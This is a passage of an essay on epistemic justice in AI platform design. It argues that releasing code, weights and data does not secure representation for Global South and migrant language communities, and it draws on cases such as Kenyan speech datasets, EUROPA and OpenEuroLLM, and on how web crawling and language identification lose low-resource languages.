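# Epistemic justice and the Global South in AI platform design: why openness alone does not secure representation

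## The claim and the ideas behind it

Epistemic justice is the fair treatment of people as knowers, who can inform others, make sense of their own lives and help settle what counts as knowledge. Scholars and activists now apply the idea to AI platforms. An AI platform is a model together with the data, tools, licence and organisation through which other people use or build on it. Much of the concern is about the Global South, a political label for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have little power over global technology. Developers often respond with openness, which means publishing software, trained models or data for anyone to reuse. Critics answer that openness is useful but does not by itself get people in these countries represented.

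*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of Kenyan speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. About 4,700 native speakers recorded it with a phone app, for 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about 16 dollars) per validated hour. The team, mostly based at Kenyan universities, put the recordings online under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, with a request form to track use. Users must credit the makers, and a disclaimer forbids surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. The licence gives any individual or entity worldwide, royalty-free permission, so a doctoral student in Nairobi and a multinational company have the same rights to the recordings.

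*NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) uses the same pair, a Nairobi researcher and a multinational, to argue that equal terms hide unequal means. Meta fits the description of the multinational. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents speech-recognition models that Meta released for more than 1,600 languages. The training data included 7,200 hours from African Next Voices, a project that Maseno University in Kenya helps to lead. The Kenyan collection appears to be the Kenyan part of that project, because its web address carries the project's initials and both have Gates Foundation money, but *Omnilingual ASR* gives no figure for Kenya alone. Meta could also draw on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, roughly 1,400 times the size of the Kenyan collection, and it trained a speech encoder with about seven billion parameters.

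The student also benefits, because Meta published its models, including a small one for low-power devices. One version can transcribe a language it was not trained on when given a few recordings paired with text. Keren and colleagues also list the African project among those that Meta supported with money or other resources.

### The argument in steps

1. Openness removes legal and technical barriers. Someone who may copy the code, the trained model or the data no longer has to ask, pay or start from nothing.
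2. Whoever sets a platform's purpose can leave people out before any question of access arises.
3. Whoever chooses what to record can leave out languages, dialects and forms of knowledge.
4. Those who label data and write tests may use concepts that other people had no part in forming.
5. Building a model takes money, computing power and skilled labour, and many who have the right to build cannot afford to.
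6. A few organisations decide what to release, change or withdraw, and on what terms.
7. Publishing a platform's parts does not by itself alter any of the conditions in steps 2 to 6.
8. So openness alone does not end exclusion.

The Kenyan case fits some of these steps better than others. The step about purpose fits worst, because the Kenyan team chose the languages itself, to cover the country's main language families, and gave 40 per cent of the recordings to agriculture and food. The step about what gets recorded fits well, even though the team was careful. The team favoured dialects common in formal media, so all the Somali recordings are in the Northern variety, the written standard. The app failed on older, cheaper phones, people over fifty were hard to recruit, and nearly two thirds of the contributors had tertiary education. Meta admitted only languages with an established writing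 system.

The project's record on concepts and decisions is mixed. The team's language leads wrote the prompts in English or Swahili and supplied translations, so Maasai speakers answered questions first framed in another language, although native-speaker consultants watched for taboos. Contributors gave informed consent, but Wanzare and colleagues do not describe them as having any part in choosing the licence. Cost is the plainest obstacle. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) attributes the difficulty of speech recognition for low-resource languages (those with little digital text or speech to train on) to the labelled data and computing power that modern systems need.

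The argument depends mostly on step 7, and a defender of openness can challenge that step. Meta's extensible model lets people add a language with a few samples, where they once needed experts and a large training run. That changes who can afford to build, even if, as Keren and colleagues concede, the results do not yet match those of a fully trained system. Of the conditions, cost is probably the easiest for openness to change. Purpose and decisions are harder to change this way, because anyone may adapt a published model but its makers still choose what the next one is for.

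Few people explicitly argue that openness is enough, but institutions have acted on something close to that view. Tarkowski reports that, according to the South Africa-based legal scholar Chijioke Okorie, funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives all rights. Tarkowski describes the assumption behind such rules as being that the most access brings the most social benefit.

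Some critics make the stronger claim that identical terms produce injustice. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, take their reasoning from *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court found that needing a copyright owner's permission burdens people with print and visual disabilities much more than other readers, and that the law cannot treat the two groups as similarly situated. Okorie and Omino make the same argument about users of African data. They illustrate it with a story in which four African researchers help to build a corpus of 20 languages, their funder releases it under CC0, and a technology giant turns it into a translation tool that local schools cannot afford. The story draws on conversations with data scientists, linguists and start-ups, so it shows how the harm could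 happen but not how often it does. Tarkowski adds that the better-equipped firm also arrives first and may fill the market before local developers have a product. The eight steps above do not depend on this stronger claim, since openness could fail to secure representation without causing harm.

### What the label "Global South" covers

One objection to the label "Global South" is that it groups unlike countries together, and China is the usual example. Tarkowski points out that a licence for African data gives Chinese AI companies easier terms because it offers them to users in any country the World Bank does not class as high-income. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wanted the line drawn between Africa and everywhere else, because power is also unequal within the South. Power is unequal within countries too. Kenya has over 60 languages, and more than 50 of them have no public digital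 resources, according to a survey that Wanzare and colleagues cite. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", which avoids the geographic reference but is just as broad. The label "Global South" is defensible for describing a shared lack of power over technology, but it misleads when a finding about one language or country stands in for all of them.

### Four things that can be open

"Open" can describe a platform's code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its data or its decision-making. People disagree about how many of these a developer must publish before a system counts as open source. The accounts by Keren and colleagues and Wanzare and colleagues show that a platform can be much more open in some of these respects than in others.

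| | What opening it allows | Meta's speech models | The Kenyan recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Anyone may run and alter the programs | Published | Open-source recording app |
| Weights | Anyone may use and adapt the trained model | Published, in several sizes | None, since the project made data rather than a model |
| Data | Anyone may inspect it and train on it | One new corpus of over 300 languages published; the internal collections are not among the released items | Published, with a request form |
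| Decision-making | Outsiders help to set purposes, rules and terms | Meta chose the languages and the design; speakers could pick their prompts | University teams chose languages and topics; community leaders advised |

A developer can open code, weights and data in an afternoon by publishing the files under a licence. Opening up decisions means changing who takes part in them, and the usual licences don't provide for that.

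### Wronging someone as a knower

The usual terms for these wrongs come from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Epistemic injustice is any wrong done to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In *Whose Knowledge Is Online?*, Causevic and Sengupta give the example of police on the street who do not believe a Black man.

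Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or cannot make others understand it, because they had no part in forming the shared concepts. Before "sexual harassment" became a common term in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her had no accepted name for what was wrong. She might well have dismissed it as flirting or thought she was being oversensitive.

Causevic and Sengupta also use harassment as their example, but they include cultures that know the concept and wilfully undermine it. That case is better treated separately, and in 2012 the American philosopher Kristie Dotson named it contributory injustice. People have concepts that fit their experience, but those with power refuse to use them. The distinction affects which remedies might help. More data from a community may fill a gap in a developer's concepts, but it does little if the developer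 already knows the concept and prefers another.

The ideas Fricker named are older than her terms for them. Gayatri Spivak, an Indian literary theorist, wrote of "epistemic violence" in "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988), an essay on how colonial rule left its poorest subjects, above all women, with no position from which the powerful would hear them. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described how Black women had built up a body of knowledge that universities did not recognise as knowledge. Dotson drew on both writers. Writers on AI have since proposed further kinds of epistemic injustice to cover machines.

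The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses "epistemicide" to mean the destruction of a whole people's ways of knowing, and his main example is colonial conquest. Reclassifying knowledge can have some of the same effect. Causevic and Sengupta quote Persephone Lewis, a professor of tribal practice from the Yomba Band of Shoshone Indians, on how indigenous science became "folklore" and indigenous cosmology became "myth". Material classified this way may survive in an archive and be free for anyone to download, while nobody consults it as knowledge.

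### The precedent in open science

Critics made much the same case earlier about open science, the movement to make research papers, data and methods free to read and reuse. Albornoz, Okune and Chan (2020), in *Can Open Scholarly Practices Redress Epistemic Injustice?*, asked whether open research practice repairs epistemic injustice or repeats it. Academic publishing, they argue, divides people into experts and the ignorant through commercial publishers' systems, accepted tests of quality and the dominance of English. Free access does not remove that division and can amplify the institutions that already dominate. They use "Global South" more broadly than the list of countries, to mean people whom unjust structures put at a disadvantage wherever they live.

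Their evidence comes from three projects in a research network that spanned Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. In South Africa, a team of lawyers and academics hoped to open up indigenous knowledge about living in harsh climates. The San communities it approached resisted strongly because, in their long experience, outsiders profited from research. The team changed course and worked with San researchers on a contract that lets communities negotiate the terms of research. In Colombia and Costa Rica, small farmers wanted to open their knowledge, hoping scientists would at last recognise it. In French-speaking West Africa and Haiti, university students lacked internet connections and computers. Their institutions also kept to colonial languages and gave little standing to oral tradition, which free access to journals would not change.

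The San and the farmers gave opposite answers on whether to share, but both wanted a say in the conditions. Albornoz and colleagues conclude that communities weigh openness by what it does for their well-being. The three cases, drawn from the project teams' own reflections, show that well-meant openness can miss what people need, which is all the modest version of the argument requires. They cannot show how often openness harms anyone. Albornoz and colleagues still think openness holds promise if those who run open projects ask who is absent and who sets the standards.

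This criticism surprised some of the movement's founders. In *Achieving Global Open Access*, Pinfield (2024) writes as an advocate since the early 2000s who found that people in poorer countries, the supposed beneficiaries, were now among the critics. One critic, Mboa Nkoudou, calls open access in Africa a poison that causes "epistemicides and linguicides" (linguicide is the killing of languages). Pinfield still supports open access but wants to add "participatory openness" and "epistemic openness". Participatory openness brings more diverse communities into making knowledge and resembles open decision-making in AI. Epistemic openness is a wider view of what counts as valid and valuable knowledge. It has no counterpart among the four parts of a platform, because a developer cannot publish it.

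Philosophers of science explain the limits of openness in slightly different ways. Leonelli (2023), in *Philosophy of Open Science*, argues that treating openness as the sharing of resources may reduce the variety of research and worsen epistemic injustice. *The Value of Openness in Open Science* (2024) treats openness as one of several core values of science, so maximum openness is not always best.

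The parallel between journals and AI is imperfect. Anyone with an internet connection who knows the language can read an open article, but 3,000 hours of open speech recordings are of little use to someone without the computers and skills to train a model on them. The argument from cost is therefore stronger for AI than it was for journals. But an open model can be changed in a way that an article cannot, so the Nairobi student can retrain Meta's model on recordings from home.

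## Who counts as a stakeholder in an AI platform

An AI platform begins with a mandate, a statement of what it is for and whom it should serve. A funder or company usually sets the mandate before anyone collects data, and later choices follow from it. If the funder asks for a model in 24 languages, the developers look for text in those languages, divide the training data among them and test the model in them. Anyone may then download the model, but it will probably work less well for speakers of other languages.

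The standard definition of a stakeholder comes from the American management scholar R. Edward Freeman, who in 1984 described one as anyone who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by their pursuit. This includes both a lender who can change a platform's plans by refusing a loan and a Somali-speaking patient in Stockholm who can suffer from a bad translation in a hospital but has no influence over the model that produced it.

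European public projects are useful cases because their funders publish calls, budgets and criteria. They also promise open models and try to reduce the dominance of English, so if openness leads to inclusion, it should do so here. Yet they leave out, among others, EU residents who speak Arabic, Turkish or African languages. These residents do not live in the Global South, but many would belong to it in the wider sense that Albornoz and colleagues give the term.

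### EUROPA and the 24 official languages

In February 2026 the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one very large open model. Its purpose was to close Europe's gap in advanced AI, according to *Turning strategy into action* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission expected the results to go to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe, and named manufacturing, healthcare and autonomous systems as key sectors.

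According to the Italian computing centre Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), only companies established and controlled in the EU could enter the challenge, with academic partners if they wished. Applicants needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the official EU languages. The published conditions gave no credit for expertise in any other language. Applicants also had to publish the new model's weights and architecture. In return, the winner would get up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's network of public supercomputers, for a year.

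In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium under the Italian company Domyn. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will cover all 24 official languages and make advanced AI more accessible to businesses, researchers and public institutions across the Union. The Commission did not mention consulting the public, or speakers of any language, in either notice. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), lists two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer society as the other members and gives a planned size of about 500 billion parameters, with release in 2027.

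EU law recognises 24 official languages. A language joins the list when a member state asks for it and all the governments agree, regardless of how many people speak it. Maltese is on the list with roughly half a million speakers, while Arabic, which has millions of speakers in the EU, is not. Turkish is an official language of Cyprus and Luxembourgish is the national language of Luxembourg, but neither is an official language of the EU.

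Still, many official EU languages are badly served. The European Commission's translation service cites a dataset in which Latvian makes up 0.09 per cent of the text, Irish 0.07 per cent and Maltese 0.03 per cent. The less-represented half of the official languages together make up 2.4 per cent. For a Latvian speaker, EUROPA's mandate improves on what the market has provided.

### OpenEuroLLM and Apertus

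Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres with 20.65 million euros of EU funding. On 3 December 2026 the consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B. Faisal (2026) reports in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* that the consortium published the weights, training data, code and training logs, which makes Prelude far more open than most models.

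*Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón et al., 2025) describes the purpose of the OpenEuroLLM project as building models for commercial, industrial and public services, which are intended to raise European competitiveness and digital sovereignty. A board of strategic partners is meant to keep the work open and suited to industry and the public sector. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's page *OpenEuroLLM* lists the consortium's own members under "Beneficiaries", the term EU funding officials use for grant recipients, and presents small companies and other innovators as the intended users.

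The language list shows how the mandate works in practice. OpenEuroLLM's guide for collecting text, together with the six large languages it sets aside as well supplied, gives 36 languages:

- the 24 official EU languages
- Norwegian and Icelandic
- Basque, Catalan and Galician, which have official status in parts of Spain
- Albanian, Bosnian, Georgian, Macedonian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian, each an official language of a country that is a candidate for EU membership.

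Turkish speakers in Berlin benefit from OpenEuroLLM's language list, but the pattern suggests that Turkish is included because Türkiye is a candidate for EU membership. No language seems to be included because migrants brought it to Europe. On its website, the project describes its scope as European languages "and other socially and economically interesting ones", but it does not explain who decides which languages are interesting.

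Every later step uses the same list. Collectors choose languages from it, giving priority to those with the least text. According to OpenEuroLLM's model card, the training mix for Prelude is about 80 per cent English, code and mathematics, and the 36 languages share the remaining 20 per cent. Each version gets a quick check with four short prompts in each of the 36 languages. Arabic is not included at any stage, and a shortage of data cannot be the reason. Oepen and colleagues built their first catalogue around three collections that each support hundreds of languages. Another European model, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), covers the 24 official languages and 11 more, including Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, because Europeans also need to translate and ask questions in languages from elsewhere. None of the 11 comes from sub-Saharan Africa.

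Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained Apertus, a public Swiss language model, on text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. That range is remarkable for a public project in a country with four national languages. However, a language can count as covered with very little text, and developers can include what its speakers have put online without consulting them. Nine of the ten organisations the team belongs to are Swiss, including a law firm, and the tenth is an Austrian research institute.

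| | Named beneficiaries | Who took part in decisions | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | Businesses, researchers and public institutions in the EU | The Commission and EuroHPC set the terms; Domyn leads the design | EU residents as speakers of Arabic, Turkish or African languages; speakers of Catalan, Basque and Luxembourgish; people outside the EU |
| OpenEuroLLM | European companies, innovators and public services | 20 partners from nine countries; a board of strategic partners | EU residents as speakers of Arabic or African languages; Luxembourgish speakers; most people outside Europe |
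| Apertus | Users in "global language environments" | Researchers in Switzerland and Austria | Most of the 1,800 language communities, as participants in decisions |

A project can also cover a language without having consortium members from the country where it is mainly spoken. OpenEuroLLM covers Maltese, Irish and Latvian, but the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform lists no project location in Malta, Ireland or Latvia.

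### What "public AI" adds

Some European policy writers want more than open release. In *European Public AI Policy Brief*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) define public AI as systems with transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to the main components and a public purpose. They recommend a family of European models that are permanently open source and democratically controlled. They also want governments to start from identified needs and accept that AI is sometimes the wrong solution.

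This would change how a mandate comes about, and it is the part of the European debate closest to open decision-making. But democratic control requires a defined public, and "European" could mean citizens, residents or speakers of official languages.

Governments mainly define their task as competing with other powers. Seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026, combining public computing power with private investment in a new laboratory (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The initiative has over a billion euros in initial funding and aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That aim is compatible with serving Arabic speakers in Marseille, but it gives nobody a particular reason to consider them.

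### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known modern defence of it in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). He started from the problem that a group cannot vote on its own membership without first knowing who may vote. Membership is usually based on shared territory or nationality, which seems reasonable because people who live together tend to affect one another. Goodin concluded that membership should depend on those effects, which territory only roughly approximates.

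Goodin then found that his own principle was circular, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Avoiding this circularity requires an electorate that includes everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible choice might affect. He accepted that this comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything.

Critics see this as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample in 1974. If four men propose to one woman, her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Some decisions belong to one person or group, however many others are affected. Other critics would limit the vote to people whom an authority can bind by law, which would exclude most foreigners from EU decisions but include residents without citizenship.

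The principle is easier to apply if a person's influence grows with what they have at stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010. A refugee whose asylum office adopts a model then has a stronger claim to influence than a programmer abroad who downloads it out of curiosity. Influence could also take a weaker form than a vote, such as a right to comment before the funder finalizes the list of languages.

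### The salience model

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model in 1997 that predicts which stakeholders managers notice, but does not justify the result. Managers' attention depends on how they perceive a stakeholder's power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make the organisation do something it otherwise would not. A claim is legitimate if others see it as proper, and urgent if it is important to its holder and cannot wait.

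A group with one of the three attributes gets little attention, a group with two gets a moderate amount, and a group with all three gets immediate priority. Mitchell and his colleagues called people with legitimate and urgent claims but no power "dependent" stakeholders. Their example was the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, where local residents had strong claims but depended on a government, a court or the company's goodwill to have them met.

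The attributes can also change. A group without power can gain it by finding a powerful ally, so under this model neglect need not be permanent.

### Both tests applied to EUROPA

Domyn's finances help to show who holds power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* that the company raised about 1.1 billion dollars, roughly 90 per cent of it debt, to expand a supercomputer it built with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Domyn (2026) also counts the United Arab Emirates as a partner in its computing plans. Its customers matter too, and heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* notes that its models are aimed at regulated sectors such as finance, defence and advanced manufacturing.

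The model's inventors left the three attributes to managers' perceptions, so the entries below are estimates from the published terms and Domyn's business.

| Group | What is at stake | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Predicted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission and EuroHPC | Public money, computing time and reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the allocation lasts a year | High |
| Domyn's lenders and partners | Repayment and future business | Yes | Yes | When debts or contracts fall due | Moderate to high |
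| European firms and ministries | A model they could run themselves | Yes, as they can decline to use it | Yes | Seldom | Moderate |
| Speakers of Latvian or Maltese | Better tools in their own language | Through their governments | Yes | Seldom | Moderate |
| Arabic, Turkish or Somali speakers in the EU | Public services may adopt a model that understands them badly | Very little | Yes, as residents and taxpayers | In a hospital or asylum office | Low to moderate |
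| People abroad whose writing may enter the training data | Use of their work without a say | No | Disputed | Seldom | Low or none |

All six groups have a claim under the all-affected principle, and people in hospitals and asylum offices have some of the strongest. Under the salience model, the groups in the last two rows are the first to be excluded. Latvian and Somali speakers may have an equal need for a good model, but Latvia has a minister in the Council of the EU and Somalia does not.

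The United Arab Emirates, an Arabic-speaking state, is one of Domyn's partners, yet Arabic is not among the languages that the Commission requires. The obstacle for Arabic-speaking residents is probably that they lack an organised body with influence over the mandate, rather than that Europeans regard Arabic as unimportant.

The salience model can also explain this outcome without assuming that anyone was prejudiced. The Commission gave applicants two months, and the official languages were a ready-made list that nobody in Brussels would dispute. Consulting speakers of Tigrinya or Kurdish would have taken longer, and no member state was asking for it.

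### Communities that speak and communities that build

Consultation can also reach the wrong people. Melissa Omino, the legal scholar who wrote with Okorie about *Blind SA*, distinguishes between the communities that keep a language alive and those that build datasets in it. Parents, teachers, singers and broadcasters keep a language alive by using it, while the researchers, engineers and volunteers who build the datasets are named on the papers and grants.

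The paid contributors to the Kenyan speech project were native speakers, but many other people who speak Dholuo or Maasai every day had no contact with it. A funder who wants to hear from "the Maasai community" can easily end up talking only to a university team.

The same gap exists in Europe. Prompsit, a Spanish language-technology company, collects Basque text for OpenEuroLLM. Its worked examples include podcasts from the Basque magazine *Argia* and the official gazette of the province of Gipuzkoa. *Argia*'s journalists and audience help keep Basque alive, while Prompsit turns the results into training data and belongs to the consortium. It looks for openly licensed files, so the publishers have agreed to reuse in general, but that gives Basque speakers no part in deciding what a Basque model should do.

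Omino's distinction therefore affects who can speak for a language. Dataset builders know what a model needs and can answer a funder's technical questions, but they do not necessarily know whether speakers want a chatbot, a dictionary or to be left alone. Speakers may also disagree among themselves, and no association represents all users of Arabic in France. This is a reason to ask several groups rather than only a dataset team, which will usually be the easiest to find.

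### The case for serving those who pay

A public European platform may have good reason to serve Europeans first. European taxpayers fund it, elect the politicians who approve it and can vote them out if it fails. Nobody expects the Kenyan government to build speech tools for Finnish. Governments may put their own public first in health care and schools, and it is not obvious why language models should be different.

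Computing power is limited too. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), project coordinator Jan Hajič called securing enough computing power for the final models a significant challenge. Training on Hausa would take time from other languages, possibly Maltese or Irish, whose speakers have few alternatives.

Epistemic justice is also an argument for European restraint, since a consortium in Milan or Prague is badly placed to decide what Dholuo speakers need. A European mandate would hardly have produced the Kenyan project's emphasis on farming. Restraint could leave room for such projects, and open release would still give them a model to adapt. EUROPA's 24 languages include English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, so it might be useful to hundreds of millions of people in Africa and Latin America without any change of mandate.

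These are strong reasons for a European boundary, but they do not support limiting it to the official languages. Arabic speakers in Brussels pay income tax and value-added tax like their neighbours, so if payment creates the entitlement, they have it too.

Contributions also come from outside the Union. The EuroHPC JU (2026) says it pools the resources of the EU and participating countries. Türkiye, a participating country, helped pay for MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Barcelona. A strict rule that payers come first would therefore put Turkish on EUROPA's list.

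Defenders of the official list can argue that most Arabic speakers in Europe also speak French, Dutch or another official language, and that public services already work in those languages. This is a fair argument for people who have lived or gone to school there for years, but it is much weaker for new arrivals and some older people, who are also the most likely to depend on machine translation at a clinic. The work needed to add a language varies greatly. Arabic has abundant text and *EuroLLM-22B* already covers it, while Tigrinya would need new data. Europe could reasonably add Arabic and Turkish now and explain why Tigrinya has to wait.

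### Duties beyond the paying public

Even if a platform may put those who pay for it first, it still owes something to the people whose data it uses. Prelude's training mix is mostly English, code and mathematics, and people in India, Nigeria and Kenya wrote some of the world's English web pages. Oepen and colleagues admit datasets to the project's catalogue if they are publicly accessible, have clear terms and do not explicitly restrict modification or use for training. The project also promises to respect websites that opt out of collection when it makes its final selection. This helps people who control a website and know how to opt out, but does little for speakers whose words someone else has posted. At a minimum, developers could record which communities their data came from and keep to the conditions on which people shared it.

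Exporting a model creates a further duty, and an open model is exported the day it is released. Prelude's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone in the world use and sell the model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists a commitment to "broad community access" among the conditions for EUROPA's competition, but does not define the community. A developer who only publishes a model cannot consult every possible user, but can state which languages they have tested and warn against unsafe uses. OpenEuroLLM does this for Prelude, with a list of languages and a notice that the model has had no safety training. A company that sells a European model to a health ministry in Senegal has chosen its users, so it has a greater duty. It should test the model in Wolof with Wolof speakers before patients rely on it.

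Openness helps here. The consortium has published how much training text it used in each language, so an Arabic-speaking group can prove that it was left out. The group may also retrain the model on Arabic at its own expense, but the consortium still chooses the languages of its next model.

The way a developer presents a model also matters. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, hopes that EUROPA will reflect "Europe's knowledge, languages and values". Europe's languages include Arabic, Turkish, Romani and Luxembourgish, so "the official languages of the EU" would be more accurate and an easy change to make. Apertus is presented as serving "global language environments", so speakers far from Switzerland can fairly ask how well it works in their languages and whether anyone where they live had a chance to judge it before release.

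## How languages and local judgement are lost in building a model

A language model can work poorly in a language even when its funder has listed that language for support. Developers copy text from the web, sort it by language, remove what looks worthless and split the rest into short pieces called tokens. They train the model on those tokens, pay people to judge its answers and then test it. Each of these stages can lose some of the language or some of its speakers' judgement. The losses add up, because even the best filter cannot keep a Swahili page that nobody collected.

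### Collecting text from the web

Most developers who publish their methods start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows links, so it reaches popular sites easily and can miss isolated ones. It also misses whatever people say on the radio or write in private chats, and it skips sites whose owners have opted out.

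The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that nearly half of all URLs are in English. In August 2026, English accounted for 49.5 per cent of websites, followed by Spanish at 6.0 per cent and German at 5.9 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Such counts exaggerate English's lead if they assign each site only one language. About 15 per cent of sites are multilingual, and these offer five languages on average, according to *WWW State of Multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online.

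*The most spoken languages worldwide* (Wanyoike, 2026) lists 1.52 billion speakers for English, 609 million for Hindi and 284 million for Bengali. Neither Hindi nor Bengali is among the top four languages by number of websites, but German, with far fewer speakers than either, is third.

Pages per speaker is a better guide to what a developer has to work with. The table compares English with Gujarati, from western India, and Amharic, from Ethiopia.

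| Language | Speakers | Share of crawled pages | Pages in a crawl of 2.16 billion | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.52 billion, including second-language speakers | About 40% | About 860 million | About 570 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 million native speakers | 0.0127% | About 274,000 | About 4 |
| Amharic | 35 million native speakers | 0.0046% | About 99,000 | About 3 |

An English speaker has roughly 135 times as many web pages as a Gujarati speaker and 200 times as many as an Amharic speaker. The estimate is rough because it combines two sources. The Gujarati and Amharic figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, which software compiled from Common Crawl's August 2026 statistics without human review. The English share comes from *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) and is an average over almost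 100 earlier crawls. Counting only native speakers of English would widen the gap.

Projects that set out to be multilingual inherit much of this imbalance. English makes up 44 per cent of the 7.6 trillion tokens in a European collection of 193 languages, according to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025).

In *African languages for AI* (The Conversation, 2025), several African researchers blame the shortage of text in African languages on decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government, and on a lack of keyboards, fonts and spell-checkers. People who can barely afford to go online are also unlikely to write much there. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte mobile data package takes more than 15 per cent of the average person's total budget, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber's *Inequalities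 in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Common Crawl has tried to fix its part of the problem by asking speakers for the addresses of websites in their languages. By September 2025, 67 people had helped add over 4,700 addresses, according to its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). This is a useful start because the crawler can follow links from each address, but the number is tiny compared with two billion pages.

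### Sorting pages by language

A program called a language identifier assigns each page a language label from a fixed list, with a confidence score. One popular identifier covers 107 languages, another 193, and GlotLID about 1,880, while the world has more than 7,000. A page in a language missing from the identifier's list is either discarded or given the wrong label.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language identifiers work on real web text. More than eighty annotators, mostly language-technology researchers, marked the lines written in their own languages, producing a test of 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. GlotLID, one of the identifiers, had an F1 score of 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on this web text, even counting only the languages it covers. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the identifier finds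 most of the text in a language and seldom applies that label to anything else.

The two tests contain different languages, which may explain part of the drop. The web test could also overstate the identifiers' accuracy, because the team used existing identifiers to choose its text. Some volunteers had hardly anything to annotate because the identifiers had found so little text in their languages.

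Language identifiers often confuse closely related languages. *CHALIS* (2026) calls these "language cousins" and gives the example of "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), a correct sentence in both Czech and Slovak. Text in the smaller language is usually mislabelled as the larger one. In *ConLID*'s (2025) tests, most errors involved a high-resource language, and the identifier gave text in Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, 15 different wrong labels.

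Pages in a large language that are mislabelled as a smaller, related one can outnumber the smaller language's genuine pages. Suppose a crawl holds a million pages in the large language and a thousand in the smaller one, and language-identification software labels 99 per cent of each correctly and mistakes the rest for the other language. The set labelled as the smaller language will contain 990 genuine pages and 10,000 from the larger one, so about nine pages in ten will be in the wrong language.

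Penedo and colleagues found that wrong-language pages sometimes made up more than 90 per cent of the collection for a low-resource language. They listed words common in one language and rare in others, then looked for documents containing none of them. In roughly a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10 per cent of documents failed the check. Removing these documents improved accuracy by almost 30 per cent in some of the languages the team audited by hand. The lists were too strict for English-based pidgins, so the team kept some rejected pages if the web address included the language's name or code.

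Developers also lose text when they discard pages whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Some use one threshold for every language, such as 70 per cent in Google's mC4 collection. Penedo and colleagues trained test models on Swahili data filtered at a range of thresholds and got the best results at around 30 per cent. Even that threshold removed almost 65 per cent of the pages labelled Swahili. Many of those pages were probably noise, since the models did better without them, but Swahili mixed with English or slang is also likely to get a low score.

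### Filtering for quality

Filters use crude signs of quality, such as how often words repeat, how long words are, how many lines end in punctuation and whether a page contains common words like "the". Rules tuned to English work badly for other languages. For example, one limit on word length cannot suit both Chinese, whose words have few characters, and German, whose words have many.

To adapt the rules to each language, Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models on data filtered in different ways. For one group of rules, they chose limits that would reject 10 per cent of the language's Wikipedia. For another, they removed the same share of text as the English rule removes from English. Where a language had no Wikipedia, they used GlotLID's training text.

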